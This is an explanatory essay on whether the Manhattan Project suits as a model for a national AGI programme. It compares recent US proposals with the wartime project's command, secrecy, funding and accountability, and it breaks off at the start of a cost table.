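# The Manhattan Project as a Model for a National AGI Project: Who Would Control It and Who Would Answer for It

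## What a call for a Manhattan Project for AGI asks for

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with help from Britain and Canada. Major General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers directed it from 1942 to 1946. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion, or $28 billion to $37 billion in 2025 money, depending on the price index. More than 90 per cent of the money went on factories and on producing uranium and plutonium, and less than 10 per cent on the weapons. American aircraft dropped two of the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Research for the Department of Energy continues at some of the project's sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

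Since 2024, a number of American officials and writers have called for a Manhattan Project for artificial intelligence, or announced that one has begun. The call that drew the most notice came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Such calls can be unclear because the wartime project was fast, expensive, state-run and secret, and a speaker who invokes it may want only one of these qualities.

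### AGI, superintelligence and the companies that build AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Writers draw the line between the two in different places, which matters more once public money depends on it. The commission, for example, defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but also required that they "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first requirement and fall well short of the second, which is close to what others call superintelligence. So it is unclear when the commission's project would have reached its goal.

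The word "superintelligence" also has an official use that has little to do with capability. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write AI, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, on the government site si.gov, covers data-centre permits and a schools competition under that name. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* included a line explaining that he was not using the word in the president's sense.

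Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. As of late 2026, these private companies employ the researchers, raise most of the money and choose when to release a model. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay on nuclear analogies in AI policy, Gibbons (2026) describes their chief executives as single individuals who make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people.

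The federal government buys from the AI companies and, more recently and loosely, oversees them. Its scientists also work with the companies' staff. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) describes a session that involved more than 1,000 department scientists and OpenAI employees. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate the government's dealings with the companies, among others, but *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that it has no statutory authority.

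Companies are already working on AGI, whereas in 1942 no company had an atomic bomb programme for the Army to take over. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats the state's small part in AI development as a break with the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Anyone who wants a Manhattan Project for AGI therefore has to say what would happen to these companies.

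The other difference is that a thief who copies an AI model's weights has the model itself. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them through training is expensive, but once they exist they are a file that can be copied. A spy who copied the bomb's drawings still needed the factories that had taken nine-tenths of the project's budget, while a spy who copies model weights needs only enough computers to run them. *Safety Features* cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that it may be impossible, without government help, to keep determined states from stealing weights. The case for a state project relies heavily on that finding, though it supports government help with security more directly than government command.

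### Speed, state direction and secrecy

Many speakers who invoke the Manhattan Project mean speed and spending. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, visiting Oak Ridge in February 2025, announced the start of "Manhattan Project 2". WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, quoted him as saying it was "critical, just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race". Oak Ridge National Laboratory's own account, *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*, also uses the comparison to convey urgency. In practical terms, Wright announced that his department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. This does not require the state to own or command an AI laboratory, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined him at a collaboration session the same day.

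A call for a Manhattan Project may not even include funding. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that set up a Department of Energy programme to apply AI to science, Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. McKenzie noted in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025) that the order itself committed no funding.

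Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the government to direct AGI development. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he objects to leaving it to private laboratories because "you can't have random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button". He wants a chain of command from the president down. He expects an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the military would not necessarily employ the researchers. He also expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily.

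Others want to copy the Manhattan Project's secrecy, or at least the physical security that made it possible. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an essay published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls for an Army role in AI. It says the Army "built the secret cities, secured the facilities" in the 1940s, which gave the scientists a protected place to work. Aschenbrenner shares this aim. He foresees AGI researchers working in a SCIF (a room built and guarded for classified material), under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave their jobs.

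These aims can conflict. The Genesis Mission's founders invoke the Manhattan Project for its ambition, but its director, the Energy Department official Darío Gil, wants much of the programme's science to be open. McKenzie reports that the day after the launch, Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler published an article arguing that scientists who use AI should make their data, methods and code available for public scrutiny. The order also calls for strict vetting of outside users and compliance with classification rules, so the programme is not fully open.

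The commission specified two measures, multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the highest priority rating that a US defence order can carry. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission had stressed partnerships between government and business. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter essay from the same week, treated the proposal as close to "government command-and-control powers" over whatever resources the race might need. Both readings are defensible because the recommendation covers money and priority at some length but leaves open who would run the programme.

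### Six questions about control

Because the label settles so little, it helps to ask the same things of the wartime project and of each AI proposal or programme.

- Who decides? Someone has to launch the project, set its goal and choose what happens to the result. The commission wanted Congress to establish its AGI programme, whereas the Genesis Mission began with a president's signature.
- Who directs? This is the person or office that gives the daily orders, hires people and picks between technical routes. President Roosevelt approved the bomb project, but Groves ran it.
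- Who pays? The money may come from Congress, from a company's investors or from both. A funder can attach conditions, and can stop paying.
- Who may know? A project may keep its work from foreign governments only, or also from the public, from most of Congress and from its own staff. Under compartmentalization, managers tell each worker only what his or her own task requires.
- Who can stop the work? A president, a chief executive, a funder or a regulator may have this power. It is worth little to someone who does not know enough about the work to see a reason for using it.
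- Who answers for it? Someone may have to explain afterwards what the project did, to people who can impose a penalty. In some cases nobody does.

Controlling something is different from answering for it, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a seventeen-year-old borrows the family car for the evening and backs into a neighbour's fence. She controlled the car that evening and chose the road, the speed and when to brake. But her father, who owns it, answers for the fence, because the neighbour has a right to ask him what happened and who will pay, he owes an explanation, and he will face consequences if it is a bad one. He can also take away the keys, which lets him stop the driving but not steer.

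Now suppose that she hit the fence at midnight, drove off and told no one. She controlled the car exactly as before, but nobody answers for the fence because the neighbour does not know who hit it. Secrecy removed her accountability without reducing her control, which is why "who may know" belongs on the list with questions that seem more directly about power.

The distinction between control and accountability also applies to the argument about AI companies. Gibbons compares their chief executives with the American president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, and sees a similar danger in leaving so much to one person. Control is concentrated in both cases, but the president faces elections, Congress and the courts, while a chief executive answers mainly to a board, investors and whoever can sue.

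Aschenbrenner's case for state direction rests on this difference. He has more trust in constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have held up for a very long time, than in the special governance structures of AI laboratories, which he says "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also expects Congress to take part, partly to provide checks and balances. But he wants the work done in secret, and courts and committees can check only what they can find out about, so his argument gets weaker as the secrecy gets tighter. It could still be right if the state kept enough people outside the project informed, but the project would have to be designed to do that, because putting the president in charge would not ensure it.

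### The comparison from June 2024 to late 2026

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
- 19 November 2024: Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, presented the US-China commission's unanimous report, with the AGI programme first among its 32 recommendations.
- 28 February 2025: Wright declared "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge.
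- 6 March 2025: Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks opposed a Manhattan Project-style push for AGI and proposed deterrence and international cooperation.
- 22 April 2025: Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted the idea of an AGI mega-project but preferred the Apollo moon programme as its model.
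- Mid-2025: Wright called the AI race "the second Manhattan project" in a post on X, according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*.
- 24 November 2025: Trump signed the order that launched the Genesis Mission.
- 6 August 2026: Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), on a Chinese business site, called the Genesis Mission the Manhattan Project of the AI age, two weeks after the Energy Department chose its first 278 projects.
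- 2 September 2026: Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, applied the label to the Genesis Mission in the British magazine UnHerd.
- 29 September 2026: Gibbons argued that nuclear analogies, the Manhattan Project among them, were steering AI policy off course.
- October 2026: Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica*, in an Italian daily, likened the new Super Intelligence Force to the secret and hierarchical wartime project, and observed that Trump had left Congress out for the time being.

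## Who commanded the Manhattan Project, 1941 to 1945

The Italian newspaper that likened Trump's Super Intelligence Force to the Manhattan Project had a strict hierarchy in mind, and the project did have one from September 1942. One general gave the orders, a committee of three supervised him, and a few senior officials stood between the committee and the president. This hierarchy took almost a year to set up, and it worked better for building the bomb than for deciding whether to drop it.

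### A civilian project until 1942

On 9 October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Vannevar Bush briefed President Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on the prospects for an atomic bomb. Bush was an engineer who headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency in charge of wartime science. British scientists had recently concluded that a bomb was feasible. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible and find out what a bomb would cost, but to come back for permission before starting production. He said he could find a way to pay for it.

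On Roosevelt's instructions, Bush also took uranium research away from the committee of scientists that had overseen it. The main decisions went to a new Top Policy Group made up of Bush, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army chief of staff General George Marshall, and James Conant, a chemist who was Bush's deputy and the president of Harvard. None of them was a physicist. The physicists Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence and the chemist Harold Urey each ran a part of the research. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account, each was in theory responsible only for his own part.

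It is hard to say when the United States decided to build the bomb. Roosevelt answered Bush's next report with a handwritten note on 19 January 1942, giving his "OK" and advising Bush to keep the papers in his own safe. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* concludes that "no single decision created" the project and that Roosevelt's approval of the full programme on 28 December 1942 was the inevitable result of many smaller commitments. By then the Army was already acquiring land for the factories.

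The Army had come in that summer, when the work was moving from laboratories to construction. Colonel James Marshall of the Corps of Engineers (not George Marshall, the chief of staff) took charge from an office in New York, and the Army named his unit the Manhattan Engineer District. He knew no nuclear physics and moved cautiously. For example, he put off buying a site in Tennessee for further study, though the scientists wanted to buy it at once. According to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*, Bush's scientists and Marshall's officers worked in parallel with nobody to settle their disagreements, which made it harder to get priority for scarce materials.

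### Groves and the committee above him

Bush's remedy was a small committee to supervise the whole project and choose an officer to run it, but the Army chose the officer first. According to a history from Y-12, one of the project's plants at Oak Ridge, two generals were already arranging the appointment of Leslie Groves while Bush was still discussing his committee. Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took over on 17 September 1942. Within two days he had secured the Tennessee site and a higher priority rating. In *Groves takes command*, a short history written for Los Alamos readers, Seidel says Groves got the rating by bluffing the official who controlled it.

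The Military Policy Committee followed on 23 September. Its members were Bush (with Conant as his alternate), Rear Admiral William Purnell and Major General Wilhelm Styer. Bush hoped it would bring scientists closer to the decisions. Seidel credits Groves with persuading the others to form the committee, and sees it as part of how Groves got a free hand in the War Department.

Bush described the division of powers that December in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942, National Security Archive copy), which he sent to Wallace, Stimson and General Marshall. The committee was in "general charge of all phases" of making the bomb and of the plans for its use, while Groves was in "executive charge of the work". Bush also listed Groves as a member of the committee, even though it supervised him. The other members depended on him for much of their information,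 although Bush and Conant also had their own contacts among the scientists.

The arrangement worked quickly on technical questions. In November 1942 a panel of industrial engineers reviewed the main ways of making bomb material. They thought gaseous diffusion, which separates the explosive form of uranium by passing uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, had the best chance of success, and recommended a 4,600-unit plant costing about $150 million. They also backed reactors, then called piles, to make plutonium at about $100 million. They doubted the electromagnetic method, which separates uranium with magnets, because it would have needed at least 22,000 cells to produce a kilogram a day, and they wanted only a 110-cell pilot plant.

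On 10 December the committee ordered the diffusion plant and a site for the reactors. It went further than the engineers on the electromagnetic method, deciding to build 500 tanks, according to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *Military Policy Committee Meeting* (1942). It planned to start on the full-sized diffusion plant without waiting for results from a ten-stage one. It had also cut a fourth method, the centrifuge, back to limited research. On 15 December Bush sent the plan to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall with an estimated cost of $400 million, and Roosevelt approved it before the end of the month.

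Groves's powers kept growing, and by 1945 he was also responsible for the project's security and much of its foreign intelligence. His deputy presided over most of the first meeting to choose target cities. Because the project was compartmentalized, few other people could see all of it.

### Oppenheimer and the contractors

J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, was among those who suggested in 1942 moving all research on the bomb's design to one isolated place. Groves agreed and made him scientific director of the new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Oppenheimer recruited the scientists and directed their research, while an Army officer who reported separately to Groves ran the site. Groves had planned to put the scientists in uniform but dropped the plan after several physicists objected.

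Oppenheimer owed his position to Groves. In July 1943 the Army's security officers were still holding up his clearance because of his links with communists, and Groves ordered them to grant it. Oppenheimer had great influence over how the laboratory built the bomb, and in 1945 he advised on its use, but he had no seat on the Military Policy Committee.

Companies and universities did most of the building and employed most of the workers, and the government repaid their costs. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state. Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos. DuPont took a fee of one dollar and gave up any patents, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War.

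These firms had real control over their plants. The engineers who reviewed the project in 1942 wanted each operating company to have full responsibility for the progress of its work and the authority to match. At Hanford, DuPont recommended the equipment, the University of Chicago's scientists had to agree, and the government accepted the result.

The firms did not have to answer for accidents. Bush asked Roosevelt to let the Army promise contractors that the government would pay for any loss, injury or lawsuit "from any cause whatsoever" connected with the work. He said there was a very slight chance that the plutonium process would cause "the complete destruction of life within a large area", and that people might bring claims many years later that would be hard to disprove. If neighbours learned that a plant had harmed them, the government would answer for it, not the company that ran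 the plant.

### Britain's right to refuse

Britain had started work on a bomb early, and British and American scientists had exchanged results freely. In his December 1942 report, Bush questioned whether this should continue now that the Army was building factories. Britain had no plans to build such factories during the war, so American designs would not help it against Germany. Bush's committee preferred to share only what the recipient could use at once. He admitted the British would be displeased and the Canadians might hold back uranium ore and heavy water, a material used in some reactors. But he thought losing the Canadian heavy water would slow the project without crippling it.

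Roosevelt accepted this advice, and the exchange largely stopped until Churchill persuaded him to restore it. On 19 August 1943 they signed the agreement reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and not to share information with others unless both agreed. Churchill also gave up any claim to industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would review the work and allocate scarce materials, subject to their governments' control.

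The consent clause gave Britain a veto over the bomb's use but not its construction. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb might be used against Japan "after mature consideration" (Churchill Archive, *Winston Churchill the atomic bomb*).

The British gave little consideration to whether they should consent to the use of the atomic bomb. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, the British military representative on the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) describes only a minor discussion between Churchill and Sir John Anderson, who was in charge of British atomic work, about the proper form for giving consent. Churchill initialled the consent on 1 July.

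Three days later Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee, meeting at the Pentagon, that his government agreed. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) show that the committee took note of this and record no debate. The consent covered any number of bombs on any Japanese target and came twelve days before the first test showed that the bomb worked.

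Nobody in London was in a good position to question it. In March 1944 Churchill had refused to tell the ministers responsible for the armed forces about the project, as his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, later reminded him in a reply quoted in the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*. Cherwell was fairly sure that Anderson had tried again in the spring of 1945 to bring the matter to Cabinet, apparently without success. After Churchill lost the general election in July, his successor, Clement Attlee, was content to issue Churchill's draft statement on the bomb, according to the UK Government's *What's the context* (2015).

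### From the first briefing to the strike order

Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945, when Roosevelt died, and received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April. Groves had prepared a long report for the meeting, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), which estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Stimson brought a three-page memorandum warning that the weapon might one day destroy modern civilisation. The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new information in that time, and cites Groves's recollection that Truman complained about having to read papers.

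The Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired, then advised on atomic policy, including how to use the bomb. Its members included Bush, Conant, officials from the Navy and the State Department, and James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state. Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Enrico Fermi served as its scientific panel. On 31 May the committee favoured using the bomb against Japan without warning. The next day it heard from executives of four companies, including DuPont and Union Carbide, and on 6 June Stimson told Truman its conclusions.

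The Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists under Groves, was responsible for choosing the cities. At its first meeting, on 27 April, it looked for urban areas at least three miles across that had strategic value. At its second, in Oppenheimer's office on 10 and 11 May, it ranked Kyoto first, ahead of Hiroshima. Wellerstein, who traces these meetings on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, quotes the committee's view that Kyoto's people were "more highly intelligent" and so better able to appreciate the weapon's significance. Because the Air Force was burning down Japanese cities one after another, the planners had it leave several untouched for the bomb.

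Stimson overruled them on Kyoto. He told Groves on 30 May that he did not want it bombed. Groves repeatedly tried to change his mind, and still called the decision interference in the 1960s. Stimson raised the matter with Truman at the Potsdam conference in July and won his support, arguing that a "wanton act" against the old capital might drive the Japanese towards the Russians after the war. Nagasaki was added to the target list only at this late stage.

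Some of the project's scientists objected to the whole plan. A group at the University of Chicago under the physicist James Franck argued in a report finished on 11 June that a surprise attack would cost the United States the world's trust and set off an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before international observers. The report went to Stimson's office, and the Interim Committee asked its scientific panel about alternatives to a direct attack. The panel replied on 16 June that it recognised a duty to save American lives and could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war (in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*). Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, had sat on the Interim Committee when it favoured an attack without warning, but later in June he changed his mind and urged that Japan be given some warning.

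Leo Szilard made a more direct attempt. He was one of the physicists behind Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting Roosevelt to the bomb. Roosevelt responded by setting up a uranium committee, as the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project* (2010) recounts. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning in detail what terms it faced.

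Anyone who opposed Groves's plans had to go through Groves to reach the president by official channels. Szilard sent the petition through the chain of command. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until 1 August. It then went to Stimson's office, where officials filed it. Truman was on his way home from Europe and almost certainly never saw it.

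By that time the order to attack was a week old. Groves had drafted it, according to Atomic Archive, and Stimson and General Marshall approved it at Potsdam. General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, signed it on 25 July. The Air Force was to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed. More bombs were to follow on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff" (Atomic Archive, *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*).

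*Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (Handy, 1945) cites the approval of the secretary of war and the chief of staff, and mentions the president only in a paragraph about who may release information. Malloy, in *Four Days in May*, nonetheless calls it the closest thing to a presidential directive on the bomb's use. Groves told an interviewer in the 1960s that people imagined a formal paper from the president naming a place and a date, but "that is not the way it was done".

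The order also left the final choice of target to the aircrew, depending on the weather. On 9 August the crew went to Nagasaki, the secondary target, after finding Kokura covered by cloud and smoke.

### How much Truman decided

Truman always took responsibility for the bombing. In his memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note*, he wrote that he had made the final decision on when and where to use the bomb. In a speech draft from December 1945, he called using it the most terrible decision a man ever had to make. For decades historians mostly argued about his motives. The National Security Archive lists disputed questions such as whether he mainly wanted to make Japan surrender or to intimidate the Soviet Union.

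Wellerstein thinks this argument starts in the wrong place. In his 2025 book he asks whether Truman made a decision at all. In Ross's summary of the case, in the review *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, the project was running by itself when Truman inherited it, and its leaders neither sought nor needed his input. Truman left almost everything to his subordinates, and his one intervention before Hiroshima was to support Stimson on Kyoto.

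Wellerstein argues that Truman misunderstood what he was approving. After the Kyoto discussion, Truman wrote in his journal on 25 July that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and not at women and children. Hiroshima did contain a military headquarters, but most of the people there were civilians. Wellerstein thinks Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and the other cities while trying to save Kyoto. He also doubts that Truman expected two bombs in quick succession. On 24 July Truman had seen a telegram that gave dates of about 6 August and 24 August, but it covered only the plutonium bomb, not the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

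The documents support the first part of this better than the second. The strike order, Groves's later account and the lack of any presidential order to drop the bomb all suggest that Truman let a plan made by others go ahead. It is harder to know what he believed about Hiroshima, because the evidence is a few private notes and letters, and people sometimes write such things to reassure themselves. Stimson had told him on 6 June that he did not want the United States to get "the reputation of outdoing Hitler in atrocities", so Truman had reason to know what American bombing was doing to Japanese cities. Publishers Weekly called *The Most Awful Responsibility* "sensational", but the Truman Library Institute gave it the 2026 Truman Book Award.

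There is much less doubt that Truman intervened after Nagasaki. On 10 August Groves wrote to General Marshall that the next bomb, originally due on the 24th, would be ready to ship on 12 or 13 August and could be dropped in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". The text is in The President and the Bomb's *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*. That afternoon, according to Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace's diary, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic attacks. He was horrified at the prospect of 100,000 more deaths, and he did not like killing "all those kids".

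The July order had let the military keep dropping atomic bombs as they became ready unless someone intervened, but after 10 August each one required Truman's approval.

### Who could have stopped the project

Roosevelt, and later Truman, could have ended the project at any time, and Stimson and General Marshall were well placed to advise them to. The Military Policy Committee could close down a technical route, as it had largely done with the centrifuge. Congress could have withheld the money, but few members knew what it was for. Britain could refuse consent to the bomb's use but could not stop the Americans from making it. Szilard and his colleagues had no power to stop anything, and their petition, written when the bomb was nearly built, was about how to use it.

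There is little sign that anyone with the power to end the project tried to. The original reason for it was fear of a German bomb, and in December 1942 Bush thought Germany might be six months or a year ahead. But he also gave Roosevelt a reason to continue that did not depend on the war. He argued that if other nations were going to have atomic power, with a possible explosive as a by-product, the United States had to have it too. The project went on without a pause when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that Los Alamos had never worked harder than in the weeks that followed.

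One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, resigned in late 1944 because he had learned that Germany had given up its attempt to build a bomb. He could not tell his colleagues why he had left.

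## Secrecy, money and Congress, 1942 to 1946

Rotblat could not explain his departure because the project's secrecy rules restricted what colleagues could tell each other as well as outsiders. Groves applied the same rules to members of Congress, who approved the project's funding. After the war, Congress took the project away from the Army but wrote much of the Army's secrecy into law.

### Need to know

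The Manhattan Project limited workers of every rank to the information their own tasks required, a policy called compartmentalization. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's history *Security and the Manhattan Project*, managers also had to divide employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work.

The Army applied these rules to purchasing and construction. It split up plant blueprints so that nobody with one part could work out the whole, told equipment makers not to build and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers spread their raw-material orders among several suppliers. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum.

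*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of these controls, traces compartmentalization to civilian scientists rather than to Groves or the Army. In 1939 and 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists in the United States persuaded colleagues to hold back papers on uranium fission. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists also tested graphite, got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. In 1940 Vannevar Bush's new research committee adopted compartmentalization, apparently to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. Groves testified in 1954 that he had never dealt with security before he took over the bomb project.

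Groves defended the rule as a way to manage people as much as a way to stop spies. He said it made people "stick to their knitting". He applied it even to the scientific leaders, saying that Compton, Lawrence and Oppenheimer would have been "frittering from one thing to another" if he had brought them into the whole project.

His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, gave another reason. In 1950 the secretary of the Air Force asked him about setting up a similar organisation for building guided missiles. Nichols replied that it was impossible in peacetime, because nobody could establish the degree of secrecy "essential to avoid interference with any such command". Secrecy kept out German agents as well as congressmen, rival agencies and anyone else who might have slowed the work down. Groves maintained that he was following written orders from Roosevelt and verbal ones from General Marshall, so he may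 not have chosen this advantage, but he did benefit from it.

Most workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford knew only about the work at their own site, and many did not know what their own plant made. At Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, officials invented a plausible but false account of the process and the product, and told employees it was being shared only to help them do their jobs. Security officers could not say why the secret mattered, so when they asked people to keep it, they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front.

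People living near the sites were harder to manage. At Hanford, residents resented the Army for taking their land and DuPont for seeking housing for thousands of workers. Lieutenant Colonel Franklin Matthias, the Army engineer in charge there, visited local service clubs to counter rumours. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters across the country not to mention atomic energy, uranium, plutonium and a list of related subjects. Compliance was voluntary, and the Office let newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news because complete silence would have attracted more attention.

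Compartmentalization also slowed the science, though people disagreed about how much. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that it had delayed the United States by about eighteen months. He said American scientists should have realised in 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium for a bomb, but the people who held the two halves of the answer could not talk to each other. The British, who had no such rules, worked it out and told the Americans in 1941. Szilard fiercely opposed Army control, and his estimate cannot be tested. However, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* gives him some support. It attributes a significant delay, before the Army was involved, to two secretive American officials, one of whom failed to pass on a draft of the British report.

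A better-documented case concerns thermal diffusion, a uranium enrichment method the Navy had been developing. Groves knew in December 1942 that the Navy had a pilot plant, but the project did not use the method until 1944. By Szilard's account, at least two scientists broke the rules to get word of it to Oppenheimer, whose laboratory then officially requested the information it already had. The Army later told visiting senators that the resulting plant at Oak Ridge had shortened the war by a week.

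### Open discussion at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer insisted that scientists from different groups had to hear about each other's problems at weekly colloquia to solve the difficult ones. Designing the bomb involved nuclear physics, metallurgy, chemistry and explosives, and a change in one could cause problems in the others. Groves also risked losing people over security. The physicist Edward Condon, whom Oppenheimer had brought in as associate director, left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that the security policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

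Groves gave way on the colloquia but kept tight control of the information that passed between Los Alamos and the other sites. In June 1943 he, Oppenheimer and Compton agreed that Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory could exchange only information that would help the work at both. They ruled out any exchange about production reactors, weapons or timetables, and named the people who could take part. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Oppenheimer soon complained that his links with the other sites were inadequate.

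In effect Groves had made the whole laboratory into one large compartment. This was easier at Los Alamos than elsewhere because the site was remote and fenced, and from late 1943 the Army also censored the mail. But anyone on the scientific staff who wanted to betray the project could now learn far more than his own task required.

### What the spies took

The project's leaders expected German spies and found none, but the Soviet Union, an ally, was much more active. In early 1943 American agents discovered that communists at Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and kept them under observation in harmless posts. In 1944 the FBI found a Soviet agent, a trained engineer, collecting technical information from staff at the Chicago laboratory.

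These successes made the security officers too confident. The project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". In *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, Aftergood (2014) published the newly declassified page containing this claim and pointed out that the claim was wrong.

Three men were then passing secrets from Los Alamos, or were about to, and the security officers caught none of them during the war:

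- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came with the British team, and the Americans relied on Britain to vet him. He worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery to June 1945, which is too late. He had started spying in Britain in 1941, and was meeting a Soviet courier in New York in 1944. He confessed in January 1950.
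- Theodore Hall, an American physicist who joined the laboratory at eighteen, approached the Soviets while on leave in New York in late 1944 and told them about implosion. The government never prosecuted him, and the public learned of his spying only in the 1990s.
- David Greenglass was an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist. He passed sketches and descriptions to the network run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. He understood much less of the bomb than Fuchs or Hall did.

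Compartmentalization probably limited what Greenglass could give away, and the spies in Berkeley and Chicago could not supply a bomb design. But it did little against Fuchs and Hall, because their jobs required them to know about implosion. The open colloquia may have added to what they learned, but Fuchs would have learned the most valuable secret he stole even if Groves's rule had been strictly applied. The failure was in vetting, and a shortage of scientists limited how strict the Army could be. Groves had said that "speed of accomplishment was paramount" in deciding whom to clear.

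By the time Truman received his first full briefing in April 1945, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, had already read stolen reports on implosion. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Secrecy had hidden the project better from the American public and most of Congress than from the foreign government trying hardest to learn about it.

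### Two billion dollars in the Army's budget

When Roosevelt approved the full programme in December 1942, Bush estimated its cost at $400 million. By the end of 1945 the government had spent almost five times as much. The figures below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission.

| Site or purpose | Spending to end of 1945 | Share |
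|---|---|---|
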